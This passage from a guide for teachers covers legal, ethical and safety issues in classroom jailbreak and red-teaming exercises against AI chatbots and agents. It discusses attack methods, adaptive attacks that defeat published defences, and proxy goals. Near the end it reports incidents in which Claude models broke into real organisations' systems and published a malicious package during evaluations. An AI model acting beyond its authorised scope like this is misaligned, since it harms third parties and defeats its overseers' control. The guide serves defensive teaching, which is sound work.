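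The consequences may affect the school. A teacher who signs up for ChatGPT for Teachers confirms that the school has authorised them to accept the terms on its behalf. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* form a contract with the teacher or the educational organisation. OpenAI's *Business Terms* bind an organisation when somebody signs on its behalf. If the class uses the school's access key, the provider will contact the school as its customer, and a suspension could interrupt other courses that use the key.

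Anthropic forbids people to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts, or to open new ones to get around its guardrails. Thirty students pasting the same attack on the same evening could look like a coordinated campaign, even if each uses a separate account. Opening another account after a ban would be a further violation, so students need to know that they should stop and tell the teacher if they are banned.

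Students who use their own accounts for the homework bear the risk themselves, even though the teacher assigned it. They accepted the provider's terms and may lose months of saved work if the provider suspends the account. Teachers shouldn't require students to use personal accounts for an exercise if they wouldn't risk their own on it.

### Breaking a contract and breaking the law

Violating a company's terms is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime. The company can close the account and could, in principle, sue for its losses. For teacher accounts, OpenAI applies California law and sends most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. SpaceXSI generally applies Texas law and has users agree to cover its costs from claims arising out of their violations, as far as the law allows. A lawsuit over one homework jailbreak would be surprising,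 but a student shouldn't have to accept that liability to pass a course.

The main federal computer-misuse law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use at work. The Supreme Court decided that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain the information, although not for that purpose.

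A student who signs in normally and persuades a chatbot to write something forbidden resembles the officer, because the student has permission to use the system, even if that use breaks the rules. The comparison is weaker if the student uses prompt injection to make an agent open another person's files, because getting a model to fetch the files doesn't make the access authorised. The student project in Anand's course that stole access keys from anyone who ran it was even closer to ordinary hacking.

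The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who studies whether a chatbot gives biased advice, for example, may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy guides federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing.

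In copyright law, Section 1201 covers breaking technical locks, while a licence such as Llama's gives permission to use and copy the model. Someone who removes safeguards in breach of the licence could lose that permission, even without accessing anyone else's computer. By contrast, a student can break a chatbot's terms with a harmless poem without copying protected material or accessing forbidden files.

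All of this is US law. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has its own test of unauthorised access, and a policy for American prosecutors has no force there. A university running the exercise outside the US should ask its lawyers about local law, particularly if students will attack anything connected to a live network.

### Ways to get permission

Running an open-weight model locally under a permissive licence is usually the simplest option. The teacher doesn't need the developer's permission, every student can have the same access, and no company will suspend the class's accounts halfway through. Students can also retrain the model, but the exercise is somewhat less realistic than one on a commercial product.

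A hosted arena is better for students who want to attack a current commercial model. The organiser arranges permission and usually provides the judging, though its age limits and publication rules may not suit a class. The permission covers only the arena's own targets, so it doesn't allow students to try an attack they find there on the developer's public chatbot.

A provider can tailor written permission to an assignment, but it may refuse or never reply. A useful request names the model, the accounts, the dates and the kinds of attack, and states whether students will seek harmful output or only a proxy goal. The provider should also agree not to suspend the named accounts for permitted work, since its automated systems may still flag that work. An informal message from a sales representative may not be enough, particularly where the terms require official consent.

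Researcher access suits a thesis or a small project better than a whole course. Under its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic may adjust its real-time safeguards for approved security work, and it has a similar programme for the life sciences. Both can reduce the number of legitimate requests that its filters block. Admission to either doesn't give general permission to jailbreak Claude, so a student who plans to attack the safeguards should ask for specific permission.

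Bug bounties pay people for finding flaws and reporting them under published rules. They can work well for an advanced student with a promising idea, but they are a bad basis for compulsory homework. Most beginners won't find anything new, and a student who does may have to keep it secret until the company responds.

### The rules applied to four assignments

A campus assistant is the hardest case because the rules that apply can depend on the underlying model. UC San Diego's TritonGPT has offered GPT OSS, an open-weight model, and hosted models from OpenAI and Google. Two students attacking the same assistant could therefore need different permissions, depending on which model each selected.

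| Assignment | Do the rules allow it? | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Students extract a secret word from the teacher's chatbot, which runs on a hosted model | Probably with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, if students attack only the teacher's instructions; SpaceXSI requires consent | Use a separate access key, tell students to stop at the word, and ask the provider if the terms are unclear |
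| Students use their own accounts to jailbreak a commercial chatbot into giving harmful output | Not without the company's permission; Google might make an exception, but a class can't count on it | Move the exercise to an arena or a local model |
| Students attack the campus assistant | Only if the university agrees, and its agreement doesn't cover the safeguards of an outside model company | Get approval in writing, fix which model students attack, and check that model's terms |
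| Students retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing | Not with Llama 4 unless Meta agrees; Apache 2.0 allows it | Choose a small model with a permissive licence, and check the rules of any company hosting it |

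## Approval from the school or university

Even if an AI company allows an exercise, the teacher may need permission from the school or university. Three approvals are easy to confuse, and having one doesn't mean having the others.

| Approval | Who gives it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| The assignment | The department or school leadership | Whether the task belongs in the course and is fair to students |
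| The test | The computing office and whoever owns the system | Whether students may attack it, when and how |
| Research on people | An ethics board | Whether a study protects the people it studies |

An ethics board might exempt a study of how students jailbreak the campus assistant because the risk to the students is low. The class would still need the computing office's permission to attack the assistant.

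### The department and the computing office

A university teacher can often set homework without asking anyone, but should tell the head of department about red-teaming or jailbreak homework, so that the head already knows what the class was doing if an alarming screenshot gets out. A school may want something more formal, like the leadership approval and parental permission forms at the Baldwin School, a girls' school in Pennsylvania.

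Computing offices are usually stricter. UT Austin's *Acceptable Use Policy for University Students* forbids scanning or probing any system without prior authorisation, and warns that being "just a student" or doing research doesn't exempt anyone from the law. The University of Minnesota's *Acceptable Use* policy forbids attempts to bypass security controls. At Murray State University, the chief information officer must approve internal security testing on the university's networks. The University of Tampa requires explicit approval for hacking even on machines inside its cybersecurity lab.

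Much of a school's or university's computing policy concerns networks and logins, so it isn't obvious that a ban on probing covers messages typed into a chatbot. But a jailbreak is an attempt to get round a control, and students could face discipline if their teacher wrongly assumes the policy allows it. The teacher can check by emailing the computing office.

### When an exercise becomes research on people

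In the United States, an exercise can need ethics review if it is research that studies people. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator gathers information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The rules cover research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, but universities also use the definition of research to decide whether class projects count as research.

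A class that attacks a chatbot and publishes the attack success rate does not appear to have studied human subjects, because a chatbot isn't a living person. The class has studied people if it also publishes findings on which students gave up first or whether the exercise taught them anything.

Most coursework isn't research in this sense. University of Michigan's *Class Assignments & IRB Approval* explains that student assignments don't normally need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the American name for an ethics board. University of Alabama's *Class Projects/Assignments* also requires no review if a project only fulfils course requirements and the results stay inside the institution.

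Research on teaching can also qualify for an exemption. It must take place in an ordinary educational setting, involve normal educational practices, and be unlikely to harm either students' chance to learn required material or the assessment of their teachers. The exemption covers most comparisons of teaching methods.

The University of Michigan's *Tip Sheet* (2024) counts innovative teaching methods as normal educational practice, which may cover a jailbreak lesson. It excludes untested material that doesn't support the required curriculum, and studies that leave too little time for required content. Adding the library chatbot exercise to a security course and comparing test scores would probably qualify, but dropping two weeks of required algebra for it probably wouldn't. Michigan also excludes studies that survey students about their mental health, so a teacher who wants to ask students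 whether disturbing output upset them should expect a fuller review.

An exempt study is still research, and somebody has to confirm the exemption. Michigan's online system confirms it automatically unless the study uses student education records, which include homework and students' interactions with online learning systems. Chat logs that students hand in for a grade would probably count as education records.

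### Why Canada reviews more coursework

Canada's national policy on research ethics, TCPS 2, covers some coursework that American universities would not review. According to the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 Interpretations* (2021), ethics boards have authority over course-based research even when its main purpose is teaching, because participants may face risks and may not be able to tell the exercise from any other study.

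Suppose students practise a research method by interviewing library patrons about what they tell the chatbot, and only the class will see the results. Michigan would normally treat this as an assignment that doesn't need ethics review, but a Canadian university would normally review it before the first interview. The Canadian reasoning is persuasive, because a patron who reveals something embarrassing faces the same risk whether the interview is for coursework or research.

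If the risk is minimal, an ethics board can let a department review the exercise, and the teacher can submit one application for the whole class. The University of Regina's *Course-Based Research Ethics Guidelines and Application Process* (2026) asks for applications at least a month before the course starts, for example by 1 August for an autumn course.

Attacking a chatbot with nobody else involved would probably not need ethics review in Canada either. The University of Waterloo's *When do student projects require research ethics review* separates course-based research from practising professional skills, such as building a prototype and collecting feedback on it. Regina also lets a teacher survey the class to create practice data without a review if the answers are anonymous and not sensitive. Students who don't want to give information about themselves need an alternative, such as answering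 as somebody else.

### Chat logs and surveys

A teacher who keeps the class's chat logs to grade them and write better hints for next year is doing ordinary teaching in both countries. McMaster University's *Research Ethics Guidance for Pedagogical Research* requires no review for course data that a teacher uses only to improve the course.

The logs may still be personal. In Hack Your Grade, some students described their own effort and accomplishments to win marks. Michigan suggests destroying data from class assignments at the end of the course or soon after. A teacher who wants material for next year could keep a few useful prompts, without names, and delete the rest.

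Six months later, the teacher notices that the attacks fall into families, like those at Sapienza, and wants to publish a paper on how the students changed tactics. At Michigan, the teacher can apply to use the existing logs. UC Davis' *Student or Medical Resident Researchers* is much stricter. Coursework is "always a class project", and no later approval can turn its data into research data. Students there who want to publish research on people, even on a blog, must apply before they start.

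The teacher could reasonably argue that a paper presenting an anonymous list of prompts is about the prompts and the chatbot, not the students. That argument is much weaker if the paper follows each student from one attempt to the next. The ethics board should decide whether the paper counts as research on the students, since the teacher has a reason to prefer one answer.

In Canada, publishing something doesn't by itself make it research, but using old course data for research normally requires a review. McMaster also requires students to actively agree if the data come from a current or future course. It may waive the consent requirement for data from previous years' courses.

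A survey that the teacher adds for a paper is easier to classify as research, because it has a research purpose from the start. It may need an application even if its questions are identical to those on an ordinary feedback form. In the US, a survey of adults can be exempt if, for example, nobody can readily link the answers to individual students. In Canada, teachers can require students to do the exercise but must let them refuse the use of their data for research.

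### What a campus licence allows

Many students use commercial models through a campus licence, which gives a university's staff and students access to an AI company's services. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* applies to ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT Enterprise and access for programs under a licence held by the University of California. Users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies as well as the university's own rules.

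UC Davis also forbids users from trying to discover the "underlying components" of the services. A teacher who writes a system prompt containing "marigold" already knows its contents, so the ban doesn't seem meant for students who extract that word. Students who try to extract OpenAI's own hidden instructions are much more likely to break the ban.

OpenAI's terms can also affect fine-tuning. Users may not use a model's output to develop AI that competes with OpenAI's products. They may use it to fine-tune models that OpenAI provides under the licence, and to build systems that sort or label data, as long as they don't distribute those systems. A class that has ChatGPT write harmless examples and then trains a small downloaded chat model on them fits neither exception. That model hardly competes with ChatGPT, but writing the examples by hand would remove any doubt about whether the terms allow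 the training.

Carnegie Mellon University's *ChatGPT EDU End User License Agreement* (2025) forbids users to generate, distribute or store harmful content with the service, so even keeping the log of a successful jailbreak could violate it. Faculty who sponsor student subscriptions must tell the students which terms apply. Drexel University's *ChatGPT Edu Terms of Use* encourage "appropriate experimentation", but the examples are tasks such as brainstorming and debugging code, so a teacher shouldn't read the phrase as permission to jailbreak.

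The licences also affect whether a teacher can use a model to score the attacks. Carnegie Mellon lets users put protected student records into ChatGPT Edu, so a teacher there might be able to have it score the class's logs. Drexel lets users enter students' names and email addresses, unless a student has marked them confidential, and refers teachers to a separate draft policy on student work.

None of these three sets of terms has a clause on classroom attacks, and neither do the ethics rules at Michigan, UC Davis or Regina. Other universities may have written one. The gap is not very surprising, since universities are still working out how to govern these tools. *Analyzing Security and Privacy Challenges in Generative AI Usage Guidelines* (2025), which examined university guidelines from 12 countries, found a need for protections designed for academic use. For now, a teacher should ask for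 written permission and not assume that an exercise is allowed because no rule mentions it.

### Before students attack a campus assistant

The University of Tennessee has a policy on penetration testing, in which people attack a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. From 1 January 2027, the policy will require each campus to set up a testing programme that covers the scope, acceptable hours, prohibited attacks, a point of contact and what happens to the findings. These requirements are a good template for a class, although they concern the university's own security programme, not coursework.

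The system's owner has to consent, and a system may have several owners. The computing office might run the assistant while the library controls the documents it reads. A session like UC San Diego's on TritonGPT could therefore need approval from more than one office, as well as any permission from the model's provider.

The approval should specify which assistant, accounts and kinds of attack it covers. Typing messages is usually safer than planting a document, because the assistant might retrieve the document for somebody outside the class. Automated attacks need a separate decision, because a script could send messages much faster than the class could type them, and some universities restrict automation. UT Austin, for example, forbids unauthorised automated use of services meant only for people.

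The dates matter because staff need to tell the class apart from a real attacker. In EDUCAUSE's training for campus staff, participants searched system logs for signs of their own attacks. A security team that finds such signs during an unannounced lesson might shut off the students' accounts. Exam week is a bad time for an exercise because other students may depend on the assistant.

The teacher also needs to know what data the assistant can access. An assistant that reads only public web pages can't reveal much, but one connected to student records could show one student another's grades. Permission from the computing office doesn't make that acceptable. During the exercise, the assistant should have access only to made-up records, or to no records. If students find real private information anyway, they should stop, avoid copying it and tell the contact.

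That contact must be able to stop the test and be available while it runs. For the library chatbot, a workable agreement might let 30 named students type messages to a copy with invented borrowing records, from 2 pm to 4 pm on one Tuesday, while a systems librarian who can switch it off is in the room. The librarian would also get a list of what the students find.

### Grades, consent and age

A student may find it hard to refuse a request from the person who grades them. Refusing is harder still when the teacher is also the researcher and wants the student's data. McMaster calls students a "captive population" for this reason. It recommends that someone outside the research team collect consent, and that the teacher not learn who agreed until after submitting the grades. The teacher should tell students about this arrangement in advance, since otherwise it won't reassure them.

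Voluntary consent can bias the results. Suppose 15 of 30 students jailbreak the chatbot. If 12 of those 15 agree to share their logs but only 6 of the others do, the paper will report that 67% of students succeeded, when 50% did. The teacher should report how many students took part and how many agreed to share their logs, and should not press reluctant students to agree.

A student who refuses to take part in the research can still attack the chatbot for a grade, and the researcher leaves that student's log out of the paper. A student who refuses the exercise itself, because they don't want to read harmful text or practise manipulation, needs another task.

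When students can earn course credit by taking part in research, Canada's Panel on Research Ethics asks that the alternative take comparable time and effort and earn a comparable reward. This is also a useful standard for the alternative to a classroom exercise that involves no research. A 3,000-word essay would not meet it as a replacement for a two-hour game. A student could instead sort saved, harmless attacks into families, explain why some failed and propose a defence. The panel also considers it coercive to withhold promised credit from students who withdraw from a study.

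Research on children has additional rules. In studies that the US Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports, a child is anyone below the local legal age of consent for the procedures involved, so a 17-year-old at university may count as a child. Unless the study is exempt or the ethics board waives the requirement, it needs a parent's permission and, if the child is able to give it, the child's own agreement. Failing to object doesn't count as agreement. One parent's permission can be enough when the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or routine tests.

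The exemption for adult surveys generally doesn't cover surveys of children, although the exemption for normal educational practices can. Canada's policy sets no fixed age for consent, which depends instead on whether a young person understands the particular study and its risks. A 17-year-old university student could therefore consent alone, subject to local law, but Regina's simplified process for coursework normally excludes children.

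Parental permission for research covers only the research. A parent may be happy for a researcher to analyse a child's answers but not for the child to get a chatbot to write threats, so a school should ask about the two separately. The permission form should describe the worst output that students are likely to see, and the school should have an alternative task ready for students who don't take part before it sends the form home.

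## Handling harmful outputs

The worst output students are likely to see depends on what the exercise asks them to make the model produce. An abusive paragraph, instructions for a poison, a library patron's home address and a command that deletes files are all harmful, but they hurt different people, so a precaution against one may not help with the others.

### Four kinds of harm

Deleting upsetting text doesn't help a student who has already read it, so the precautions have to be in place beforehand: limits on topics, a warning and an easy way to stop.

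Dangerous information, such as instructions for a weapon, may not upset the student who reads it. The harm comes later if somebody uses it, so a content warning is useless. The best precaution is for nobody in the class to produce such instructions. The exercise loses little as a result, because neither the student nor the teacher could usually tell whether the instructions would work.

Private data in a model's output can harm the person it describes, who usually isn't part of the class. Instructors can address this by filling the target system with invented records, though a model may still produce an address that looks real. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 916 attempts to get personal information among the attacks that Anthropic had collected from paid workers. The model seemed to have invented some of the addresses, but other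 details, such as social security numbers, were hard to check. The researchers removed the personal information that their filter caught.

When a model has tools, its actions can do damage even if no one reads the output. Redacting the log afterwards won't restore a deleted file, so the teacher has to limit what the model can access before the exercise starts.

### Secret words and other proxy goals

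A proxy goal avoids most of these problems. Examples include the library chatbot's "marigold" and the A that Bent's grading chatbot mustn't give. A teacher could also use a fixed number, such as a price that a sales chatbot must never go below. Another option is a canary, an invented string planted in a document so that anyone who sees it elsewhere knows the document has leaked. All of these are easy to check and safe to print in a student's report.

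Harmless stand-ins for dangerous outputs can also expose real weaknesses. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) defines an unsafe output as any that contains the word "purple". Existing defences, some based on fine-tuning and others on processing the input, failed to block the word. A defence that can't enforce such a simple rule is unlikely to do better with a vague one like "nothing dangerous". *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams built defences to protect a secret string, and attackers got past every defence at least once.

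However, a secret word may be easier to extract from a model than dangerous knowledge. Developers train models specifically to refuse requests about weapons, and may add classifiers for them, but only the librarian's instruction and some general training protect "marigold". The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes safeguards that vary hugely with the type of request, with biological misuse among the most heavily defended. Two leading systems were released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one as the other on such requests.

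Contest results are consistent with this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality and 8.9% for prohibited content. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about secret words.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of plain requests about violent crimes and 20.3% of plain requests about sexual content. When the testers added jailbreaks, the rates for all categories were between 14.8% and 22.7%. Jailbreaks may therefore weaken strong and weak safeguards to a similar level. But every category was a real hazard, so the benchmark can't show how often jailbreaks would get a model to reveal a secret word.

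A class that extracts the secret word "marigold" from a system prompt in 15 of 20 attempts learns that a system prompt is a poor place for a secret. The same model wouldn't necessarily give out weapon instructions 75% of the time. What students learn about how the attack works probably applies to harmful requests much better than the success rate does.

A forbidden school subject makes a good compromise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models from 2024 refuse mathematics, then tried eight jailbreaks on them. With a system prompt forbidding the subject, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused over 99% of school-level problems. Because every problem had a known answer, the researchers could check whether a jailbroken model was still any good. They called the loss the jailbreak tax:

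jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

Here *B* is the original model's accuracy, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak. If a model gets 90% right before a jailbreak but only 45% after, the tax is 50%. Some jailbreaks barely reduce accuracy, while the worst cut it by as much as 92%. Students can repeat a small version of this with arithmetic and see that getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

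### The George Washington University lab

A proxy goal can make harmful outputs much simpler to handle. In George Washington University's lab, for example, the study assistant's documents contain fake secrets that serve as canary markers. If one appears in a reply, the student can document the leak without exposing anyone's real data.

The model runs inside the student's Colab session, so the attacks don't go to a model company. GWU calls this setup self-hosted, but it runs on Google's computers rather than the student's laptop. At the end, the lab's notebook bundles the student's attack log and analysis for download.

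Canaries don't stop a student from asking the same small model for something vile, so the rule about stopping at "marigold" applies to the markers too.

### What harmful text does to the people who work with it

Some courses will still want students to look for bias or abuse, and then somebody has to read the harmful outputs. The closest evidence comes from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). In it, 20 students and graduates of regional universities, which many Koreans look down on, spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like them. They made 82 attacks and judged 52 successful.

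Distress and negative emotions both rose, with large effect sizes. Participants also thought others saw their group less favorably, though their own self-esteem hardly changed. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well, but 14 said the session was too short.

The insults in this study were about the participants themselves, which made it harsher than most homework. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so it was also gentler in some ways. There was no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a tiring task. No participant reported lasting distress, but the researchers did not measure distress again days later.

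Content moderators, who review harmful posts for a living, fare much worse. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for contractors outside the US and followed a US sample of 45 that included a comparison group of data labellers and support staff. In both samples, about 26% of the moderators scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. Moderators who rated their workplace culture worse tended to be more depressed, so hours of exposure alone don't explain the depression.

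How often people see distressing content does seem to matter. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) found moderate to severe distress in about a quarter of 160 moderators at one company. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored about the same as those who saw it less often. This is fairly reassuring for a one-off lesson, but moderators reported their own exposure, and those already struggling may count more of their work as distressing.

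Attacking a model can also make people feel guilty, because they helped to produce the harmful text. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) compare this work to playing a villain. They cite an experiment in which people showed stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual character they knew wasn't real. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22. They found that red-teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they did at the task. One red-teamer preferred prepared prompts because it was reassuring not to have thought them up.

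The nine red-teamers in that survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material. Students in a two-hour class have much less exposure, so rates of illness among professionals are a poor guide to how students will react. A better guide is an experiment by Kimble, Koide and Flack (2017), summarised in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about an assault. Their distress was highest immediately afterwards and lower two days and 14 days later. Students who met the criteria for a provisional PTSD diagnosis were more distressed at all three points. A teacher should expect the topic to cause brief discomfort in some students and to be unsuitable for a few.

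### Limits, warnings and debriefing

The simplest limit is to use only text, since red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* found images and video especially hard. Sexual content involving children should be off limits in every exercise, partly because it can be illegal to create even with a model. Students should choose their own topics from a list that includes mild ones, as Anthropic let its red-teamers do in 2022. Choosing also spares students from explaining why a subject is painful. No student should have to try to make a model produce stereotypes about their own group.

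Content warnings help less than many people expect. *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) cites meta-analyses in which warnings made people more uneasy beforehand but didn't change their emotional reactions to the material or whether they avoided it. A warning is still worth giving, because students can't agree to something they don't know about. Like the permission form, it should name the likely content and mention the alternative task.

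Students also need to be able to stop partway through. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who quit, and one participant ended the task ten minutes early. In a classroom, the teacher can mark the completed part of the log without penalizing the student for stopping. Copying the study's trauma questionnaire would be a mistake because teachers shouldn't collect that information, and a private way to opt out serves the same purpose.

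*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) also suggests breaks and mood checks. In the Korean study, participants rested and did a short breathing exercise before an interview and debriefing. A class could spend its last ten minutes on something similar. The teacher could explain that the model's output continued a scene the student had set up and was not a judgment of the student, and say where to find counselling. A short message a few days later may reach someone who said nothing in class. None of these studies tested whether a debriefing helps, but it takes little time.

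### One output, from the screen to deletion

Suppose a student has permission from the company hosting a model to attack a practice chatbot that runs on it, and gets the chatbot to write a threatening letter to a named person at a street address. Other students may see the letter on the screen. The student should stop there, since a second letter would prove nothing new, and shouldn't post a screenshot in the class group chat.

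By then several copies already exist:

| Copy | Who can read it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The student and anyone sharing the account | Delete it after handing in the work |
| The application's own log | The teacher and whoever runs the server | Restrict access and set a deletion date |
| The model company's records | The company, possibly including human reviewers | Check how long it keeps them before the lesson |
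| The student's attack log | The student and the markers | Redact it before submission |
| Backups and synced folders | Whoever administers them | Switch off syncing, or include them in the deletion |

When a student uses a local model, the company doesn't get a copy of the log unless the student pastes it into a hosted assistant. GWU lets students ask AI agents whether their attack logs are specific enough, which is sensible when the log contains only canaries but would be a bad idea if it contained the threatening letter.

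In the submitted log, the student replaces a threatening letter with a description, such as "about 200 words, threatens a named person, gives an address", but keeps the date, the model and the judge's verdict. If the output is dangerous information, the student should also remove the prompt, because anyone could use it to get the information again. A marker who doubts the result can look at the original in the application's log.

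Automatic redaction helps, but someone still has to read what's left. Ganguli and colleagues used a filter to find patterns such as phone numbers, checked a sample by hand, and warned that the filter could miss some personal details and flag harmless text. They also gave reviewers a preview of each conversation and let them skip it. Teaching assistants who mark attack logs deserve the same preview and the option to skip.

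Students should submit the log to a restricted course folder, not by email or on a class forum. Course staff have to keep the unredacted copy until the deadline for grade appeals. If students can appeal until 31 January, one named person should delete the copy and any backups on 1 February. Staff can keep the redacted version for next year's teaching if it no longer identifies anyone. Files of altered model weights have to be deleted separately, as the fine-tuning exercises showed.

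Publishing a class's whole collection of attacks is much harder to justify. Anthropic released its 38,961 attacks in 2022 after weighing the benefit to researchers against the chance that someone would train a harmful model on them. A class's collection would rarely be as useful to researchers.

### Reporting a weakness

Most successful classroom attacks don't need to be reported. The flaw in GWU's assistant is deliberate, and a leaked "marigold" usually means the librarian relied too much on a system prompt. A weakness is worth reporting when it seems to lie in a company's model or filters, or in software that other people use.

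A useful report gives the product and version, the date, the steps, how many attempts worked and what an attacker could gain. One example is enough, with the harmful part cut to what the company needs to confirm the problem. The teacher should check whether the company's safe harbour covers the work, then send the report through the company's published channel. A report about a campus assistant goes first to the contact named in the approval.

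How long a class should wait before publishing a prompt it has reported depends on the company's policy. If the policy gives no period, 90 days is a common convention in software security. A flaw reported on 15 October would then stay private until 13 January, after many autumn courses have finished. If the company doesn't reply, the teacher should send a reminder rather than treat silence as permission to publish.

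The class can usually discuss the finding sooner in general terms, such as "a role-play got past the output filter", but the teacher should ask the company first because it may have a rule about telling third parties, as Anthropic does. The exact prompt can wait until the company has fixed the problem or agreed to the prompt's release. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model may never get a fix, so a prompt that produces harmful output from such a model should stay private even after the developer replies.

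### When the target can act

An agent can do damage while it is running, before anyone can redact its logs. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag cybersecurity tests with fictional targets. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

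*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes tests in which models reached real systems. In one, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

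In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded instead that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped by itself, but continued in most re-runs.

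A teacher can't count on an agent to notice that it has left the exercise. Neither a prompt that says "you have no internet access" nor a supplier's assurance isolates the agent. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, both missed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search, through 141,006 test runs, also missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

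Before the lesson, the teacher should log in to the machine the agent will use and try to open an outside website, install a package and reach the rest of the school's network. All three attempts should fail. The teacher should repeat the test after any change to the setup. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in ".example" or ".test", which nobody can register.

Anthropic said live log monitoring was one measure that might have caught the problem, and thought a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have helped. A class needs both, plus somebody in the room who can switch the agent off. If the agent still reaches a real system, the teacher should stop the exercise, keep the log and tell the system's owner. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic notified its partner and contacted the three organisations it knew about at the time.

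Giving an agent internet access on purpose needs just as much care. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate British government test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given access and still took unauthorised actions.

GWU's lab would need changes before it could host an agent. Its Colab session needs the internet to download the model, and the notebook connects to the student's Google Drive. This matters little while the assistant only writes text, but if a teacher added a tool for running commands, like the one in Portland State's exercise, a planted instruction might lead the assistant to access the student's files. An agent version should run on a separate machine with no personal accounts, and the teacher should download the model first, then disconnect the machine from the internet.

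The tools can also enforce limits. *Cybersecurity Education with Generative AI* (Badal, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a summer camp where 40 school pupils attacked a network audio device using tools that checked the target and limited the rate of requests. An agent's tools could similarly reject any address outside the lab, regardless of the model's output.

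## What the attacks teach about why robustness is hard

A model's refusals depend heavily on wording, unlike those of a tool that rejects every address outside the lab however an agent words its request. Most students who attack a model for an afternoon will notice the effect of wording, but it is harder to work out why it occurs or to judge how far the result applies to other models and attackers.

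### One success and 15,000 failures

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If one student gets the library chatbot to leak the word "marigold", the weakness is there even if the rest of the class makes 999 attempts and they all fail.

Boaz Barak made a stronger version of this point in his Harvard course in autumn 2025. According to Ege Cakar, a student who wrote up the class, Barak treats any attack as a lower bound on what attackers can do. His example was MD5, a 1991 method for giving every file a short fingerprint. Researchers found a flaw in one of its components in 1993, and by 2004 they could make two different files with the same fingerprint. Many people dismissed the attacks as academic. In 2012, investigators discovered that the Flame malware had used the flaw to forge a Microsoft certificate.

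Failures prove much less. Suppose every attack of a certain kind has the same chance *p* of working, and *n* independent attacks all fail. We can then be 95% confident that

p < 3 / n (approximately)

because a higher *p* would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which by this rule puts the success rate below 0.02%. A class whose 300 attempts all failed could only rule out rates above 1%.

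Even these limits apply only if the next attacker uses the same kinds of attack, and a good attacker changes approach after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, one defence that uses special symbols to show the model which text to trust let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

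The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people succeeded in all of them. This comparison somewhat overstates the people's advantage, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it. It still suggests that a defence that has survived only a fixed list of old attacks has barely been tested.

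### What three fields mean by "secure"

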